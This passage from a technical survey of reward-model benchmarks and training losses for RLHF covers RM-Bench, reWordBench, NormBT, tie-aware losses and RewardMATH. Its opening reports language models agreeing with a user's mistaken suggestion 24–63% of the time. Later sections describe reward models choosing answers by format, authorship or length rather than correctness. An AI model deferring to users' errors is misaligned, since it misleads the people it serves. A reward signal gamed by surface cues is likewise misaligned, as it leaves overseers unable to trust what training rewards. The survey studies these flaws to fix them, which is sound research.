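Removing a direction works only if it contains little that the model needs. Fein and colleagues also added a user's mistaken suggestion to questions that each model could otherwise answer correctly. The models then agreed with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement didn't solve this, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

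### What an edit isolates

An edit shows how a feature affects a response's score only if it changes nothing but that feature, and language models rarely make such isolated changes. In an example from *RATE* (2024), a response that began with a vowel scored −7.6. A language model rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed some typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When the language model rewrote that version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Neither rewrite had those typos, so their equal scores show that the first letter had no effect.

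*RATE* uses this double rewriting to test for biases, and suggests that apparent length bias may come mainly from naive comparisons. RM-Bench has the same weakness as those comparisons, because its Markdown answers are originals while its short answers have been rewritten twice. Some of the effect we have attributed to style may therefore come from rewriting. That would change the explanation for a hard accuracy of 28% on mathematics, but the reward model would still have usually preferred the wrong solutions.

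The two answers in a pair can also differ in more than the inserted error. In the longer versions of the cat answers, the correct one gives the year of the thought experiment and Schrödinger's nationality, and the wrong one omits both. Some chat labels are more debatable than a label based on a wrong final answer to a mathematics problem. A hard pair may compare a correct 40-token summary with a full account of nearly 500 tokens that contains one error, and some readers would learn more from the full account.

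Inserting an error keeps the two responses similar, but planted errors were easier than natural ones in Malik and colleagues' study, so RM-Bench's chat scores may be too high. Its mathematics and code errors are natural, but the paired solutions can use different methods and so differ in more than the error.

Edited pairs also can't be used to measure how often a reward model will meet such pairs in training. RM-Bench weights easy, normal and hard pairs equally, but this weighting isn't an estimate of how common each type is. If a policy wrote nearly everything in one style, so that 80% of its pairs were normal and the rest were split evenly between easy and hard, the 2024 leader would get about 73% right. If the policy tended to pad its wrong answers, so that 50% of its pairs were normal, 40% hard and 10% easy, the leader would get 65% right. Only samples from the policy could show which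 mix is more realistic.

### Edits that should leave the ranking alone

RM-Bench changes the style of one response relative to the other, whereas *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) mostly makes the same kind of change to both. It takes pairs from RewardBench and applies 28 edits that should preserve the meaning, or at least the ranking. Some are mechanical, such as putting ten quotation marks around each text. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typos, paraphrases and repeated translation into Spanish and back. A third group targets particular subjects, for example by shortening variable names in both programs.

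Accuracy fell for reward models of all kinds and sizes, often to below 50%. Among the seven models that produce scores, the most accurate one on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate for 18 of the 28 edits.

In RewardBench, every correct mathematics solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading, so a model can pick the correct solution by its format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The mathematics hadn't changed, so the model must have been using the format to choose in many of the pairs.

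Some drops are less clear evidence of a fault. For back-translation and for deleting a random word, Wu and colleagues accepted any result that an automatic measure rated at least 0.7 in similarity to the original. They also checked samples by hand, but a deleted "not" could pass the automatic test and reverse a sentence's meaning. This risk matters most for subtle-error pairs, and it doesn't arise when the edit only swaps the answer format or adds quotation marks.

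### Ignoring wording without missing the decisive word

To make reward models steadier, Wu and colleagues trained one to give paraphrases similar scores. They started from responses with human ratings, had a language model paraphrase each response, and added a second term to the usual loss:

loss = (score − rating)² + α × (score − paraphrase's score)²

The second term grows as the two scores move apart, and α, set to 10, controls how much that term counts. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench pairs before and after the edits.

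| Category | Standard, original pairs | Standard, edited pairs | Paraphrase-trained, original pairs | Paraphrase-trained, edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

On Chat Hard, the drop caused by the edits shrank from 16.6 points to 8.7, but more than half of that change came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original pairs. Accuracy on the edited pairs is the better measure. It rose by 3 to 4 points in three categories and fell by 2 points in Safety.

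Paraphrase training helped mostly on edits that the model hadn't trained on. In one of these, Wu and colleagues copied the correct response in front of the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it. The standard model's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 28.2%, while the paraphrase-trained model's fell from 82.6% to 65.8%. On paraphrases, the drop in accuracy hardly changed for Chat Hard (6.6 points without the training, 6.4 with it) and grew slightly for Reasoning (4.9 to 5.5). These two categories have the most subtle-error pairs.

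The lower accuracy on original pairs may not matter in practice if the standard model was exploiting quirks of RewardBench. But training a model to ignore changes in wording could also make it less sensitive to a one-word difference that determines which response is better.

A simplified case shows how. Suppose an error moves a response's vector by a distance d along some direction, and paraphrases move it back and forth along the same direction with a mean square of τ². If the gap should be g, then minimizing the squared error in the gap plus α times the mean squared difference between paraphrases gives

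learned gap = g × d² / (d² + ατ²)

With d = 1 and α = 10, the model keeps 91% of the gap when τ is 0.1 but only 53% when τ is 0.3. The penalty does little harm if the backbone already distinguishes the pair "superposition" and "entanglement" from a pair of paraphrases. Otherwise, the penalty shrinks the gap that matters most.

One way to address this is to train on both kinds of edit. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, had a language model identify the qualities that matter for an answer, such as factual accuracy, and rewrite the answer to improve or weaken one of those qualities, so that one version was better. They then attached the same two texts to an unrelated question and labeled them a tie, since neither answers it.

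A model can fit both labels only if the changed word's effect on its scores depends on the prompt. Ignoring the word fails under the original question, where it decides the winner, and always rewarding it fails under the other question, where the texts tie. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model ordered wrongly or with low confidence, so the extra training concentrated on difficult cases.

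Their method raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 7.2% on Reasoning and 13.2% on Safety. It also made the models more robust on reWordBench. The ties also help with the imperfect rewrites that *RATE* describes. A rewrite that makes an answer less accurate may also shorten it, but the tie discourages the model from scoring either text higher because of its length.

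## Training experiments that change the loss

Srivastava and colleagues added training pairs without changing the loss. Other researchers keep the training pairs fixed and change how strongly the loss corrects the model on each pair, which can test explanations for misordering. If reward models misorder subtle-error pairs because the standard loss corrects too weakly on them, strengthening that correction should raise accuracy, mainly on those pairs.

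In the earlier mathematical example, the gradient at the score layer had length 1.2 for the misordered close pair (gap −0.5, distance 2) and 3.6 for the correctly ordered distant pair (gap 1.5, distance 20). Each new loss changes both lengths.

### A margin inside the loss

Meta used its annotators' ratings of preference strength in training Llama 2's reward models, by subtracting a margin m from the score gap:

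loss = −log σ(gap − m)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and m is larger when annotators see a larger difference. With m = 3, a pair with a gap of 3 has a loss of 0.69, the same as a tie under the standard loss, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

The margin raises the prediction error from 1 − P to σ(m − gap). Suppose annotators rate the close pair "much better" (m = 3) because of a decisive bug, and the distant pair only "slightly better" (m = 1). The prediction error rises from 0.62 to 0.97 for the close pair and from 0.18 to 0.38 for the distant one, which makes their gradients 1.9 and 7.6. The distant pair's gradient was three times as large as the close pair's and is now four times as large, even though the close pair got the larger margin. This happens because a large enough margin can more than double the prediction error of a correctly ordered pair, but not that of a misordered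 pair, which is already above 0.5.

This fits Meta's experience. Wang, Zheng and colleagues note that Meta's margin helped mostly on pairs that were already easy to tell apart. They also tried margins based on the average gap from their ten reward models, but the margin alone brought only minor gains on the pairs with the strongest preferences.

Meta later dropped the margin because its benefit shrank as the dataset grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta also filtered out pairs with similar responses. But for some prompts, it had annotators edit the chosen response to improve it, then trained the reward model to rank the edited version first. The edited version can be clearly better than the original even when their wording is similar.

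### The margin as a multiplier

In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues moved the margin outside the logarithm:

loss = −m × log σ(gap)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so a "much better" pair counts as if it appeared three times. Unlike a margin inside the loss, the multiplier can triple the gradient of a misordered pair. With the ratings in our example, the close pair's gradient becomes 3.7 and the distant pair's stays at 3.6. These ratings assume that annotators notice the bug. If they miss it, they may rate the pair "slightly better" or prefer the broken program.

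The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on 6,766 pairs with each loss and tested the results on RewardBench.

| Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin inside | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Margin as multiplier | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

The multiplier gave the best overall score, but the standard loss was best on Reasoning, the category with the most subtle errors. When the researchers started instead from a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the multiplier beat the standard loss on Reasoning as well, 96.7 to 95.4. The multiplier's effect on Reasoning therefore depended on the starting model, so these results don't show that it helps a model detect subtle errors.

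### Label smoothing

Label smoothing treats every label as if it had a small chance α of being wrong:

loss = −(1 − α) × log σ(gap) − α × log σ(−gap)

With α = 0.1, the loss for any pair is lowest at a score gap of log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. Smoothing reduces the prediction error by exactly 0.1 at smaller gaps, and training narrows larger ones.

Xie and colleagues argue that smoothing is bad for close pairs because it weakens their already weak updates. But smoothing weakens the updates from distant pairs more. In our example, it reduces the close pair's gradient from 1.2 to 1.0 and the distant pair's from 3.6 to 1.6. If only the relative size of the gradients mattered, smoothing should help close pairs.

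Three groups have tested margins and smoothing on models trained on pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference datasets. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, used Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) adds results for Gemma 2 2B, a newer model of similar size. Xie and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on 80,000 pairs. The table gives accuracy on the Reasoning section of RewardBench.

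| Model and number of training pairs | Standard | Margin inside | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.8 | 72.7 | 60.2 |
| Gemma 2B, 80,000 | 75.4 | 73.0 | 72.3 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 65.3 | 72.5 | 77.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | 75.0 | 64.6 | 75.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 | 78.3 | 68.3 | 83.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 80,000 | 71.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 57.9 | 43.6 | 79.7 |
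| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 69.5 | 64.8 | 72.3 |

Smoothing raised Reasoning accuracy in six of the eight settings, and the margin lowered it in six. But the effects were inconsistent. With 40,000 pairs, smoothing raised accuracy by 22 points for Mistral 7B and lowered it by 5 for Gemma 2B. A margin helped Gemma 2B with 40,000 or 400,000 pairs but hurt it with 80,000 in a different group's experiment. Reasoning scores evidently depend heavily on the details of training, so a difference of a few points between two single runs is weak evidence that one loss is better than another.

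### Losses that allow ties

With all of these losses, a near tie still enters training as a win for one side. The Rao-Kupper model (1967) adds a third outcome, controlled by a number θ of at least 1:

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + θ × exp(b))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A beats B) − P(B beats A)

With θ = 1 there are no ties. With θ = 5, two responses with equal scores tie two-thirds of the time. The first formula equals σ(gap − log θ), so the loss for a pair with a winner is the margin loss, with the same margin for every pair (1.6 when θ is 5). Pairs labeled as ties get a new loss, which is lowest when the scores are equal. With θ = 5 and a gap of 1, it pulls the scores together about as hard as the standard loss would push them apart.

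Davidson's model (1970) instead sets

P(tie) = ν / (exp(gap/2) + exp(−gap/2) + ν)

where a larger ν means more ties. The two models disagree about what happens when developers throw ties away. Under Davidson's model, the remaining votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the standard loss still learns the right gap. Under Rao-Kupper with θ = 5, a true gap of 1 would look like a gap of 1.6, because the close calls that would have moderated it are gone.

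Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, study what happens when labelers must pick a winner and choose at random when two responses tie. They prove that the standard loss then learns reward gaps that are too small. With the tie parameter θ = 5, a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.58 and a gap of 3 to 2.1. The order of the responses never changes, so forced choices alone can't explain misordering, but other errors can reverse a smaller gap more easily.

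Their experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO bases a response's score on how much more likely training has made it. Correcting for the shrinkage raised a very small model's accuracy on HH-RLHF from 53.3% to 60.4%.

They also had two language models mark ties among the more than 160,000 pairs in HH-RLHF. One marked 847 and the other 3,553, a far smaller share than the 27.5% of LMArena votes that named no winner. Tie-aware training did best against ordinary DPO when the training data contained only ties. However, every score gap in DPO starts at zero, where the tie loss has no gradient, so training on ties alone should leave the tie-aware model unchanged. Ordinary DPO most likely made its model worse by training on arbitrary winners.

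That is still a reason to label ties as ties. In *Reward Lightning* (2026), which covers reward models for generated video, a tie-aware loss brought the score gaps for tied pairs close to zero and kept large gaps for clear wins. But when two responses differ by a subtle error, a correct label still names a winner, so the tie-aware loss only adds a constant margin for those pairs.

### NormBT: dividing by the distance

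Xie and colleagues' own loss, NormBT, changes the factor that the others leave alone. It gives each pair a weight that is inversely proportional to its representation distance:

weight = average distance / (this pair's distance + ε)

loss = −weight × log σ(gap)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The average distance is a running one. After each batch of training pairs, the new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch's mean. Distances change a great deal during training, and without the average, the size of every update would change with them.

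The researchers treat the weight as a constant when they compute the gradient. Otherwise, the model could lower its loss by moving two vectors apart in any direction, which would reduce the weight without improving the order.

If the average distance is 10, the close pair in our example gets a weight of 5 and the distant pair gets 0.5. The table compares the gradients under each loss, using the same ratings as before.

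| Loss | Close pair, wrong order | Distant pair, right order |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Margin inside | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Margin as multiplier | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Label smoothing | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| NormBT | 6.2 | 1.8 |

Only NormBT gives the misordered pair a clearly larger gradient, and it does so without strength ratings. It doesn't fully remove the effect of distance, because the change in a pair's gap depends on the square of the distance and NormBT divides by the distance only once. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step raises the close pair's gap by 0.12 and the distant pair's by 0.36, a ratio of 3, compared with 29 under the standard loss.

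### NormBT's results on RewardBench

Xie and colleagues first checked the effect of representation distance in practice. Among pairs with nearly the same score gap, the gradient of the whole model grew steadily with distance. Of RewardBench's four categories, Reasoning had the smallest average distance and the smallest gradients, while Chat and Safety pairs were much farther apart.

They then trained Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback and, separately, on a curated Skywork dataset of about the same size. They tuned the learning rate for the standard loss, so NormBT's gains weren't due to an untuned baseline. Each table cell shows accuracy with the standard loss, then with NormBT.

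| Model and data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 95.3 → 95.8 | 40.4 → 39.8 | 78.0 → 78.0 | 75.4 → 80.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 95.5 → 96.9 | 49.9 → 49.8 | 81.7 → 84.2 | 71.7 → 76.9 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 81.3 → 83.8 | 73.4 → 73.5 | 82.4 → 82.5 | 77.5 → 80.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 86.0 → 83.8 | 78.3 → 78.7 | 89.9 → 88.8 | 67.1 → 74.6 |

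Reasoning improved in all four settings, by 5.3 points on average. No other category improved consistently. In the last setting, the two categories with distant pairs got slightly worse, as we would expect if NormBT reduces their weight.

Reasoning scores are erratic, so the repeated runs matter more than any single row. Xie and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, using five random seeds per loss. Average Reasoning accuracy rose from 65.3% to 70.5%, a gain of 5.2 points (±2.1). If ±2.1 is one standard error, the gain is about 2.5 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it, though the possibility isn't negligible.

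The researchers also took the RewardBench pairs that only one of the two models ordered correctly and sorted them by the distance between the two responses in the original Gemma 2B, before any reward training. As the theory predicts, NormBT's advantage was largest among the closest pairs and smaller at medium and large distances.

One pair it corrected consists of two JavaScript functions meant to count sentences beginning with the word "I". To check the opening sentence, the working version looks for an "I" followed by a space. The broken version looks for a space followed by an "I", so it misses an opening sentence that begins with "I".

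### Evidence against a simple reading

Gradient clipping alone raised Gemma 2B's Reasoning accuracy from 75.4% to 78.0%, about half of NormBT's gain. Clipping shrinks a batch's gradient when it exceeds a limit. It scales every pair by the same amount, so it can't shift weight from distant pairs to close ones within a batch. Part of NormBT's gain may therefore come from avoiding occasional oversized steps. Using strength ratings as a multiplier did about as well as clipping, at 78.1%.

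The Chat Hard results also count against the idea that weak updates explain most misordering. Under either loss, Gemma 2B scored about 40%, below chance, when trained on Unified-Feedback, and over 73% when trained on the Skywork data. Better training data taught the model to reject well-written answers to the wrong instruction, but reweighting the old data did not.

Removing the running average cut Reasoning accuracy to 65.0%, ten points below the standard loss. The weights still favor close pairs without the average, but the size of every update changes. If distances average 10, dividing by them without multiplying by the average makes each update about ten times smaller. The model may therefore have learned too little, and a higher learning rate might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

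Other measures of distance didn't work either. Weights based on the angle between the two vectors left Reasoning at 75.4%, and weights based on the average vector of all tokens lowered it to 71.0%. The only measure that helped was the distance between the final-token vectors, which is also the only one that appears in the score layer's gradient. This is fairly good evidence for the gradient argument, because the other measures should have helped too if NormBT worked just by emphasizing similar texts.

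Combining NormBT with the multiplier scored 80.8% on Reasoning, practically the same as NormBT alone. We might have expected the combination to do best, because it gives the largest weights to pairs whose responses have similar representations in the model but differ widely in quality. Xie and colleagues suggest that margins can hurt when the ratings are noisy, and noisy ratings could also explain why the multiplier made almost no difference here.

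### Results on other benchmarks

The improvement is smaller on other benchmarks, where Xie and colleagues compared one standard model with its NormBT counterpart.

| Benchmark | Standard | NormBT |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 54.0 | 55.8 |
| RM-Bench, code | 50.2 | 50.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 84.6 | 83.8 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 59.5 | 60.7 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 29.5 | 32.5 |
| RewardBench 2, Math | 40.4 | 43.2 |
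| RewardBench 2, Precise Instruction Following | 23.8 | 31.9 |
| RewardBench 2, average | 30.1 | 34.2 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, average | 50.8 | 51.3 |

NormBT left accuracy on RM-Bench's code pairs at chance. The two programs in each of these pairs are separate attempts, whereas those in a RewardBench pair are near-copies, so the vectors in an RM-Bench pair are probably farther apart. NormBT also added only 0.02 points on the code test in Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark meant to predict how well a reward model will work in RLHF. NormBT may help a model compare two near-copies without making it much better at judging whether a program works.

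Most of the 3-point gain in hard accuracy on RM-Bench seems to come from a weaker preference for elaborate style. In the simple model from the discussion of RM-Bench, the effect of style falls from about 0.78 to 0.72, while the effect of correctness rises only from 0.24 to 0.27.

The gains on RewardBench 2 are larger but come from few prompts. The 2.7-point gain in Math is five of 183 prompts, and the 8-point gain in Precise Instruction Following is 13 of 160. The standard model had done no better than guessing on exact constraints.

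### When the close pair is a near tie

NormBT also gives extra weight to near ties that have a small representation distance. Suppose two almost equally good responses have equal scores, and 55% of labelers prefer the better one. Each label pushes the score gap up or down with a strength of 0.5, but the average push toward the right order is only 0.05. A weight of 5 raises the average push to 0.25 and the push from each label, right or wrong, to 2.5. If each pair has only one label, a wrong label gets the full weight and no other label for that pair offsets it.

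Xie and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They removed pairs with identical ratings and argue that a small distance in their datasets usually means the pair is hard rather than pointless. HH-RLHF would be a tougher test, since the average of ten reward models contradicted about a quarter of its training labels. A developer could reduce the risk by applying the extra weight only where annotators agree or where a program has checked the answer.

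### A penalty on the whole batch

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) had already derived the same gradient formula for the score layer in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, but drew a different conclusion from it. In their models, the length of the weight vector w stayed close to 1, and the vectors of chosen and rejected responses moved farther apart throughout training. They argue that this growing separation makes the vectors' lengths vary too much, so the model generalizes poorly to new prompts and to responses from unfamiliar language models.

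Their remedy leaves the weight of each pair alone and adds a penalty for each batch:

penalty = λ × (average of all scores in the batch)²

As written, this penalty formula doesn't restrain extreme scores, although Hong and colleagues say it does. Scores of 10 and −10, for example, average to zero and incur no penalty. The gradient they give is proportional to each response's own score, which would follow from penalizing the average of the squared scores instead. Neither version gives extra weight to a misordered close pair.

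They tested the penalty on RM-Bench with Llama 3.1 8B and the Skywork data.

| λ | Easy | Normal | Hard | Mathematics | Code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.4 | 74.0 | 47.8 | 62.1 | 53.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.001 | 85.0 | 73.5 | 52.1 | 61.2 | 53.9 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 81.9 | 72.5 | 55.7 | 60.1 | 53.1 | 70.0 |

The penalty reduced the reward model's bias toward elaborate answers but did not make it better at finding errors. Hong and colleagues take the higher hard accuracy as a sign that the reward model captures subtle differences better, but normal accuracy, where the styles match, fell by 1.5 points, and overall accuracy on mathematics fell by 2. In the same simple model as before, the effect of style drops from about 0.63 to 0.38, while the effect of correctness drops slightly, from 0.57 to 0.53.

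Xie and colleagues found much the same when they tried this penalty on Gemma 2B. Reasoning accuracy was 74.4%, a point lower than with the standard loss and 6 points lower than with NormBT. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, tested a related penalty on the sum of the two scores in each pair and left it out of its final recipe.

### From the loss to the policy

Hong and colleagues then trained a policy, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. After an adjustment for length, the policy won 8.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 when trained with the standard reward model and 9.0% with the penalized one (λ = 0.001). The difference is small, but the average response was also 39% shorter with the penalized model, as we would expect from a reward model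 with a weaker bias toward long answers.

The evidence for NormBT extends only as far as best-of-N sampling. Xie and colleagues drew up to 402 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, selected the one each reward model scored highest, and scored the selected responses with a larger reward model. Responses selected with NormBT scored higher than those selected with the standard loss, the two margin losses or label smoothing. But the larger model was trained on all of Unified-Feedback, the source of the tested models' training pairs, so it may miss the same flaws they do, including subtle errors.

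Xie and colleagues did not train a policy with NormBT, and they list full RLHF runs as future work. No independent group seems to have replicated their results yet. Their largest model had 3 billion parameters, and we don't know whether NormBT would still help a larger backbone that already separates a working program from a broken copy.

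## What scores on reasoning pairs measure

NormBT raised accuracy on RewardBench's Reasoning category but not on RM-Bench's code pairs. Both benchmarks pair correct solutions with incorrect ones. A reward model can rank such a pair correctly by solving the problem, by finding the faulty step, by recognizing who wrote each solution, or by having trained on similar pairs. Only the first two help much in RLHF, where one policy generates all the solutions.

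### Clues in RewardBench's mathematics pairs

In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, humans wrote the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones, so a reward model that favored human-written mathematics could score 100% without checking any steps. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) criticize the pairs for this reason in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*. The correct solutions tend to be shorter because people often skip steps that a language model would write out. The answer format is another clue to which solution is correct, as Wu and colleagues showed by swapping the two formats.

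The labels seem sound. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) searched several benchmarks for labels that stronger models tend to contradict, and flagged only four of the 1,120 Reasoning pairs they analyzed. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, the dataset behind these pairs, are wrong. But those annotations mark individual steps, and an error about one step doesn't necessarily change which solution is correct.

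### Nine wrong solutions for each problem

Kim and colleagues built the RewardMATH benchmark to remove some of these clues. It has 483 problems, each with one correct solution and nine wrong ones. Each correct solution is GPT-4's rewrite of a human-written one, and several language models wrote the wrong ones. A reward model gets credit for a problem only if it scores the correct solution above all nine others, so random guessing would earn credit on about 10% of problems.

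Harder rules alone would lower every model's score. We can estimate the drop by assuming independent, normally distributed errors, as we did for RewardBench 2. The table compares this estimate with the results in *AceMath* (2024), a report on language models and reward models for mathematics.

| Reward model | RewardBench mathematics | RewardMATH, predicted | RewardMATH, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
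| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7 | 92 | 20.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9 | 84 | 22.2 |
| InternLM2-7B | 94.9 | 76 | 37.3 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 78.5 | 38 | 51.3 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 92.6 | 69 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0 | 80 | 68.5 |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1 | 85 | 68.9 |

ArmoRM has the highest RewardBench score in the table (98.7%) and the lowest RewardMATH score (20.5%). Under the same assumption, its RewardMATH score corresponds to ranking the correct solution above any one wrong solution about 64% of the time. That is far below 98.7%, so most of its success on RewardBench must have come from something other than mathematics. The equivalent figure for Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, a specialist mathematics model, is about 92%, so most of that model's drop comes from the stricter rules.

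Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B did better than predicted. It is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and *AceMath* suggests that the steps missing from human solutions lower its RewardBench score. Missing steps can therefore lower a better model's score, even though they give a weak model a useful clue.

Rankings also changed in Kim and colleagues' own tests. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, one of the top models on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, scored lower on RewardMATH than the model that came last on RewardBench. Most general language models scored close to zero when they rated each solution separately, because they gave right and wrong solutions the same rating.

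The specialists' training data probably explain much of their advantage. *AceMath* trained its reward models on 356,000 problems with six solutions each, and 14 language models wrote most of those solutions, both right and wrong. Authorship was therefore a much weaker clue to whether a solution was correct than it was in RewardBench. AceMath-7B-RM scored 20 points higher than InternLM2-7B, which is about the same size.

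RewardMATH's correct and incorrect solutions still differ in authorship, since GPT-4 rewrote every correct one. A reward model that gives lower scores to GPT-4's style could get all nine comparisons wrong. A follow-up by the same group, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025), recommends using many right and wrong responses from a variety of models, with as few differences as possible apart from correctness.

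### The same coding tasks with different mistakes

The code pairs in RewardBench and RM-Bench both come from HumanEvalPack, a set of programming tasks. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists results on both benchmarks for several older models.

| Model | RewardBench Reasoning | RM-Bench mathematics | RM-Bench code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 97.3 | 57.5 | 53.1 |
| InternLM2-7B | 94.5 | 71.4 | 49.7 |
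| SteerLM 70B | 90.6 | 53.0 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 88.1 | 67.5 | 63.6 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 86.3 | 60.2 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.0 | 67.3 | 47.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 62.6 | 54.4 |

ArmoRM scored 97.3 on RewardBench's Reasoning section and 98.7 on the section's mathematics pairs. Mathematics makes up half of the Reasoning score, which implies that ArmoRM scored about 96% on the code pairs. It scored 53% on RM-Bench's code pairs.

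ArmoRM's style preferences can't explain the whole drop. If it were just as good at finding RM-Bench's errors but always picked the more elaborate response when the styles differed, it would score 100% on easy pairs, 96% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones, for an average of 65%. Its actual score of 53% means that it was also worse at finding the errors.

The most likely reason is that the mistakes differ in kind. In RewardBench, the wrong program is a working program with a bug inserted, and the inserted token often looks out of place. In the prime-factor function, for example, the broken version loops over candidates `j` but tests `isPrime(n)`. Language models learn to predict the next token, so a reward model built on one might detect that `n` is unexpected there without determining what the function returns.

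GPT-4o wrote both programs in each RM-Bench coding pair and made the mistake naturally. Liu and colleagues started with 984 tasks and kept only the 228 for which GPT-4o produced both a right and a wrong solution. Both programs therefore tend to look plausible. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding that natural errors are harder to detect than planted ones.

This explanation would be easy to test with a language model that has had no reward training. If that model gives the working program a higher probability in most of RewardBench's pairs but not in most of RM-Bench's, a high Reasoning score may partly measure how well a reward model detects unusual tokens.

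### Scoring a solution without its problem

A reward model should need to see the problem to check a mathematical solution. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* by removing or changing parts of the input to four reward models. These models were trained to predict whether a solution is correct, not on preference pairs, so the results may not carry over fully to ordinary reward models.

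The researchers had a language model (the policy) write several solutions to each problem, used the reward model to pick one, and checked that solution's final answer. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests for two combinations of policy and reward model. The stronger policy is a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, and the weaker one is a general model with 1 billion.

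| What the reward model received | Stronger policy, best of 16 | Weaker policy, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model, one solution | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Problem and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Full solution without the problem | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Full solution with a different problem | 65.4 | 24.0 |
| Problem and first half of the solution | 64.6 | 32.6 |

Selecting responses with the reward model raised the stronger policy's accuracy by only 2.1 points. Xu and colleagues emphasize that removing the problem from the reward model's input lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, but that is about 20% of the gain. With the weaker policy, about 30% of the gain was lost. So the problem matters, though less than we might expect.

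One reason is that a solution usually contains much of the problem. If it begins by listing a triangle's angles as 27°, 73° and 80°, the reward model can check most of the work from there. But without seeing the problem, it can't detect whether the policy copied 73° as 37° and then reasoned correctly from the wrong number.

The reward models used the problem when it was provided. With the weaker policy, attaching the wrong problem eliminated the benefit of selection. Changing the numbers in a problem also generally altered scores more than removing the problem did, especially for school word problems. These results suggest that the models' scores reflect whether the problem and solution fit together and whether the steps look coherent, which is useful, although a coherent solution can still be wrong.

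### Judges that solve the problem first

A generative reward model can work out its own answer before it compares the two solutions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained a family of models to do this. The training has two stages:

1. A stronger model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes explanations of why the chosen response in a pair is better. The new model learns to imitate about 8,700 of these explanations.
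2. The new model judges more pairs and receives a reward of +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning makes the reasoning behind successful verdicts more likely.

The instructions tell RM-R1 to classify each prompt as chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes criteria and applies them to the responses. For reasoning, it solves the problem and then compares both responses with its own solution. Some versions of RM-R1 skip the first stage of training because they start from models that had already learned to reason from 800,000 examples by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

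The largest of these, with 32 billion parameters, scored 91.8% on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs and 74.1% on its code pairs. The best earlier results in the comparison were about 73% and 63%.

The smaller versions help show where the gain comes from. The next table uses results from *RightDiff* to compare two 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 models with two other generative reward models, JudgeLRM and RightDiff.

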